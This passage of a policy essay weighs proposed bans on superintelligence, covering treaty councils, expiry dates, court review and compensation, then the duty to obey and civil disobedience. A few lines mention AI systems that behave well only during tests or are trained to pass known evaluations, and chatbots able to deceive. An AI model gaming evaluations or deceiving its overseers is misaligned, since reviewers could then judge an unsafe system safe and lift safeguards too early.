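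Stokes worries about China gaining an advantage, whereas Yudkowsky wants to stop both China and America. But a government that wanted only to hold back its rival could easily claim to want to stop both. Supporters of a treaty can answer that this danger exists with or without one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how adversaries might start a preventive war if they feared that America was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents its treaty as a way to avoid such wars, because inspections and a procedure for disputes give frightened governments an alternative to attacking.

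### A few powers supervising the rest

MIRI's treaty would begin with the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council, and other countries would join later. The Council would decide unanimously, so either member could block a finding that it had cheated. Countries outside the Council, such as Brazil or Nigeria, would have no such veto. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* would bar countries that stay out of the treaty from owning chips that could help to create a superintelligence. Nobody would bomb them just for refusing to sign, but they would have to follow rules they had no part in making. King objected to laws on that ground when the people bound by them had no vote.

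The content of MIRI's rules is fairer than that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the limits on training also apply to the United States and China. Still, those two countries would start with the best existing models and most of the expertise, and other countries would have to buy access from them or do without. Resolution 487 affirmed the right of all states, "especially the developing countries", to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and poorer countries could fairly ask for something similar with AI.

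Great powers have been reluctant to accept supervision themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work, with no country able to veto punishments. The United States meant to keep its own bombs until the system was running, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reconsiders a similar international monopoly for AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The paper also finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

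The council could be broader, like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids chemical weapons to every member and has an executive council of 41 states with seats for each region. Such a council might react too slowly to a secret training run, which is the best argument for leaving emergencies to a few powers. But speed matters less for writing the rules or reviewing a strike afterwards. A superintelligence would threaten Kenyans as much as Americans, so Browne's argument gives Kenya a good reason to want a worldwide ban, but no reason to let Washington and Beijing judge their own compliance.

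## Keeping a ban just, and what to do if it is not

Similarly, within a country, a Home Secretary who enforces a ban should not be the only judge of whether the country still needs it or whether a particular order is fair. Drafters can build in safeguards, though most also give a determined company some way to delay or dodge the law.

The two bills contain fewer of them than one might expect. The table compares ControlAI's May draft with what Sanders, Casar and their offices have published about S. 5493.

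| Safeguard | British draft | S. 5493, from its sponsors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None | None mentioned |
| Regular review of the danger | Every six months, but only of the official precautions | An expert board gives advice |
| Condition for lifting the ban | None | For the pause only |
| Court review of orders | No appeal, though judicial review remains possible | None mentioned |
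| Penalties scaled to fault | Judges must weigh seniority and precautions | Up to 20 years |
| Exemption for safety or medical work | None | None mentioned |
| Limits on the use of collected data | Yes | None mentioned |
| Compensation | None | None mentioned |

The British draft is better at protecting people who come forward. The Home Secretary must set up one scheme for developers who report their own accidents and another for whistleblowers, with anonymous channels and immunity for those who act in good faith. But the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, and the main offence is in Part 2. An engineer charged through section 22, which is in Part 4, could argue that the immunity applies, but nobody should have to rely on that argument before reporting. Parliament could solve the problem by changing "Part" to "Act". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade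 Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, lists whistleblower protection among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, so protecting whistleblowers would be worthwhile even without a ban.

### Do expiry dates work?

An expiry date protects people from a ban whose reasons no longer apply, because the ban ends unless legislators vote to renew it.

The best-known American example is the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to end after four years. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and set a new expiry date for the other two, including the power to demand business records. It then postponed that date several times.

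Few people knew that the National Security Agency was using the business records power to collect most Americans' phone records until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the investigation. In 2015, supporters of the power could not get enough votes to renew it, and it lapsed for almost two days until Congress agreed on a version that ended the bulk collection. The power lapsed again in March 2020 because the two chambers could not agree on another extension.

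So the expiry date achieved very little for 12 years, and then gave critics a lot of leverage once they knew what Congress was renewing. Britain's experience is less encouraging. Parliament rushed through the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after the Birmingham pub bombings, and kept some version of it in force until permanent legislation replaced it in 2001.

An expiry date can also end a law that most people still want. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years. It let the law lapse in 2004, although polls showed most Americans supported the ban.

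A lapse would be more dangerous with AI. A company could stockpile chips and start training as soon as the ban expired. Legislators could not fairly punish it later for work that was legal at the time. One solution is for the ban to become a licensing system when it expires. Developers would then still need permission for the most dangerous work if legislators failed to agree on a renewal.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a temporary testing programme rather than a ban. According to BillTrack50, the programme would examine how close AI systems were to superintelligence and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The version on Congress.wiki requires developers to take part and puts the Secretary of Energy in charge. Seven years is reasonable for tests but too long for a law that sends people to prison based on predictions about AI,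 because those predictions may change a lot within two or three years.

### Reviewing the danger and ending the ban

Snowden's case suggests that a renewal vote is only as good as the information legislators have. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary has to justify the official precautions to Parliament, but nobody has to ask whether researchers have since learned to control a superintelligence or whether the original fears were sound.

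MPs would also struggle to check what they were told. Inspectors may test a company's models in secret, and the Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions. The secrecy is sensible, since a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them. But the draft already gives Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee the government's full emergency plans, and it could easily add the test results.

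If the whole ban came up for review every six months, companies would lobby constantly, and some might put off obeying it, hoping it would soon end. A full review shortly before each renewal vote would probably be enough.

Researchers also need to know what would end the ban, because otherwise its supporters can respond to every advance in safety by asking for more. Stan quotes Sanders as saying that when you are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes," but a driver can also release them. S. 5493 provides for lifting only the pause, and only once a department is operating, which would show that the government is ready but not that AI is safe.

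Somebody independent has to judge whether the condition holds. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to do so. Each company judged for itself whether it was keeping its promise. An outside panel would be better, but if a system behaved well only during tests, the panel might mistake it for safe, and the ban would then end too early.

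### Fair treatment while the ban lasts

Both bills set the same maximum sentence for a person who sets out to build a superintelligence and one who is reckless about it. Judges can give the reckless person a shorter sentence, and the British draft lists factors for them to consider. A lower maximum for recklessness, perhaps five years, would protect careless engineers more reliably. Prosecutors would lose some leverage over senior managers whose intentions they could not prove, so Parliament might keep the higher maximum for people who ignored a direct warning.

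Safety researchers have a stronger complaint. They sometimes train a model to behave dangerously on purpose, to test whether they can detect and correct the problem. Like the security researcher, they may commit the main British offence by doing so. But if Parliament exempted all safety research, every laboratory would claim to be doing it. It would be wiser to exempt only experiments that an outside body had approved beforehand, and to limit the size of the models used in them.

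Medicine needs a different kind of exemption, because nearly every AI company hopes to cure diseases. Roll Call reported that Casar was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs" and said the American bill would not pause all AI systems. Legislators could protect those breakthroughs by exempting systems that lack the listed abilities. That would exempt a model that can only read X-rays, which is harmless whoever owns it, but not a general system that can break into computers, which is as dangerous in a hospital as anywhere else.

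Inspectors will collect trade secrets and perhaps private conversations, which a government might want to use against tax evaders or political opponents. Section 37 of the British draft prevents this by allowing officials to use confidential information only to carry out the act or to investigate offences under it. Read strictly, it would also stop an inspector who discovered a murder plot from telling the police, so it needs an exception for threats to life. The draft sets no date for deleting the information. It also lets the Home Secretary share material from an annual report with any foreign government, which has to promise not to pass it on, but only "so far as practicable".

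Compensation is the safeguard that could most easily ruin a ban. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane, it paid owners about £90 million for the guns and equipment they handed in. It would be fair to compensate a small laboratory in a similar way if a ban suddenly made its lawful equipment useless. Paying the largest companies for lost profits would cost so much that ministers might not dare to enforce the law, and it would reward those companies for racing to build advanced AI. Compensation can also go to the wrong people. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

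### Redrafting the suspension notice

Section 26 of the British draft, on suspension notices, is the clause that most needs court oversight. It would allow the Home Secretary to stop a company's work for ten years based only on a reasonable belief.

Sobel and ControlAI were more careful in a separate proposal. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how it would let a minister shut down data centers in an emergency, as part of a bill on cyber security. TechRound reports that operators would have legal options and, wherever possible, notice before a shutdown. An AI laboratory deserves at least these protections when the minister has weeks to decide.

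At present, under subsection (4), a notice lasts until the Home Secretary withdraws it or its period runs out. Parliament could replace that subsection with these:

> (4) A suspension notice takes effect at once. It ends after 14 days unless the Secretary of State has applied to the High Court to confirm it.
>
> (5) If the Secretary of State has applied, the notice remains in force until the court decides, but for no more than a further 28 days.
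>
> (6) The court may confirm the notice, for up to six months at a time, only if the evidence shows a material risk that the activity will contribute to the development of an ASI system, and no less restrictive measure would be adequate.
>
> (7) The court must hear the recipient, who must receive enough of the evidence to answer it, including the result of any test under section 25.
>
> (8) If the Secretary of State had no reasonable grounds for the notice, the Secretary of State must pay the recipient's direct losses.

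Suppose the Home Secretary suspends a training run because a secret test showed that the model was getting much better at hacking. Under the May draft, the company could ask for judicial review, but the judge would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally. The company might not know what the test had found, because inspectors can forbid it from keeping the detailed results.

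Under the new version, the Home Secretary would have to go to court by 15 March and get a decision by 12 April. A reasonable belief would justify the first six weeks, and after that the government would need evidence. If the judge confirmed the notice on 12 April, the court would have to review it again by 12 October.

The company could not keep training during the hearing, because the notice would stay in force. The greater danger is that a judge might lift a notice by mistake, and a mistake about superintelligence could be irreversible. To reduce that risk, Parliament could keep the notice in force for another few weeks while a higher court considered an appeal. Subsection (8) might also make ministers too cautious, so it applies only when they had no reasonable grounds.

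### Does the researcher have to obey?

If Parliament passes the ban without any of these changes, a researcher who finds the arguments for catastrophe weak and thinks the law unjust must decide whether to obey it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people in a nearly just democracy normally have a duty to obey even unjust laws. Every method of making laws will sometimes produce bad ones, and majority rule could not work if people obeyed only the laws they agreed with. But he thought this duty holds only if the burdens of injustice fall fairly evenly on different groups over time and the law does not take away basic liberties. He doubted that a minority that suffers injustice year after year has this duty.

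AI researchers are not such a minority. A researcher who loses a project because MPs overestimated the danger has a grievance, but Rawls would probably expect them to bear it. The duty would be much weaker if the government jailed people for publishing papers, or enforced the ban mainly against researchers of Chinese descent.

Raz went further and denied any general duty to obey the law, even in a just state. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), he argued that people should refrain from murder because murder is wrong, whether or not the law forbids it. On this view, a driver who meets a red light on an empty desert road may have no moral reason to stop. People still have to ask what good their obedience would do in each case, so they can't ignore a law just because they dislike it.

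Both philosophers would probably tell the head of a frontier laboratory to obey. Rawls would point to the fair vote, and Raz to the danger and the need for rival laboratories to stop together. They might disagree about the hobbyist who has a copy of a popular chatbot, which S. 5493 arguably bans because it can deceive people. Rawls would probably want the hobbyist to delete the model and complain to Congress, since the burden is light. Raz could reply that deleting one copy would protect nobody when millions of people have the same model.

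### Breaking the ban in public

Rawls defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who practice it accept arrest, as King did in Birmingham, to show that they respect the law in general. Rawls thought it justified only if the injustice was serious and clear and ordinary political appeals had failed. When several groups had equally good reasons to disobey, he also wanted them to coordinate so that they did not all disobey at once and cause order to break down.

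A researcher who openly trained a forbidden model would probably fail to show that the ban is a clear injustice. Rawls was thinking mainly of violations of basic liberties, because arguments about other policies depend on complicated facts. Whether a ban on superintelligence is unjust depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence is, which is a very complicated factual question.

The danger to other people is a bigger obstacle. Rawls thought that acts likely to injure others were incompatible with civil disobedience. Training a model is not violent, but Raz observed that peaceful acts, such as a strike by ambulance drivers, can do more harm than violent ones.

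The researcher may sincerely believe that the model is safe. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why sincerity is not enough. They called the problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose 100 laboratories could each build a system that would kill everyone. Each studies the question independently and has a 97% chance of recognising the danger. The chance that all 100 recognise it is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one goes ahead in good faith.

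Researchers at real laboratories read the same papers and make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Still, researchers who are almost alone in wanting to proceed should wonder whether everyone else has noticed something they missed. Some who disagree with them work at the same companies. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

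Rawls wrote that if a government passed a vague and harsh law against treason, it would be wrong to commit treason in protest, but people might break traffic or trespass laws instead. A researcher could block the entrance to the Home Office, or openly break a part of the ban that endangers nobody. The hobbyist could report the chatbot to the FBI and invite a prosecution, which would put the strangest reading of the American bill before a jury. Publishing a forbidden paper is riskier, because readers might copy a dangerous method and publication could not be undone.

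The case for breaking the ban directly is strongest when obeying it would kill someone. Suppose a badly drafted ban outlaws a model that a hospital has used for two years to detect sepsis. A doctor could reasonably keep using it while asking for an exemption, because the patients are already in the hospital and two years of use give good reason to think that the model will not overpower the state. A researcher who hopes that a far more capable model will cure sepsis cannot make the same argument, because nobody has two years' experience with that model.

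### Courts, lobbying and refusal

Researchers can resist a ban in ways that put nobody at risk. In the United States, people who face a credible threat of prosecution can often challenge a law without breaking it first. Bernstein challenged the encryption rules this way, and the government loosened them during his case. Courts are most useful against faults that judges know how to recognise, such as a vague offence or an unfair procedure. They are much less likely to overrule a legislature's judgment of how dangerous superintelligence is.

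A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated would therefore do better to lobby for repeal. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, and its opponents can speak just as openly. But lobbying is slow, and people may be in prison in the meantime, as crack offenders were while Congress ignored its own experts for 15 years. If the ban had an expiry date, the researcher's side would at least have a vote to prepare for.

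Other people can refuse to help enforce the ban. Rawls called it *conscientious refusal* when someone disobeys a direct order on grounds of conscience, without necessarily trying to change the majority's mind. If the Home Office told an inspector to investigate only researchers of Chinese descent, the inspector could refuse and keep inspecting everyone else, which would make the ban fairer without weakening it. A cloud company that refuses to report a suspicious customer is harder to defend, because it may be hiding the kind of project the ban is meant to stop. Under the British draft, the company would face a civil penalty.

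Whole states can also refuse to help enforce a ban. In 1923 New York repealed its own Prohibition law and left federal agents to enforce the national one with much less help. American states can still do this, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress cannot order state and local police to carry out a federal programme. If California refused to help with an AI ban, federal inspectors could probably manage at first, since they would have only a few large laboratories to watch. They would need local police much more if people could do the forbidden work in small private spaces.
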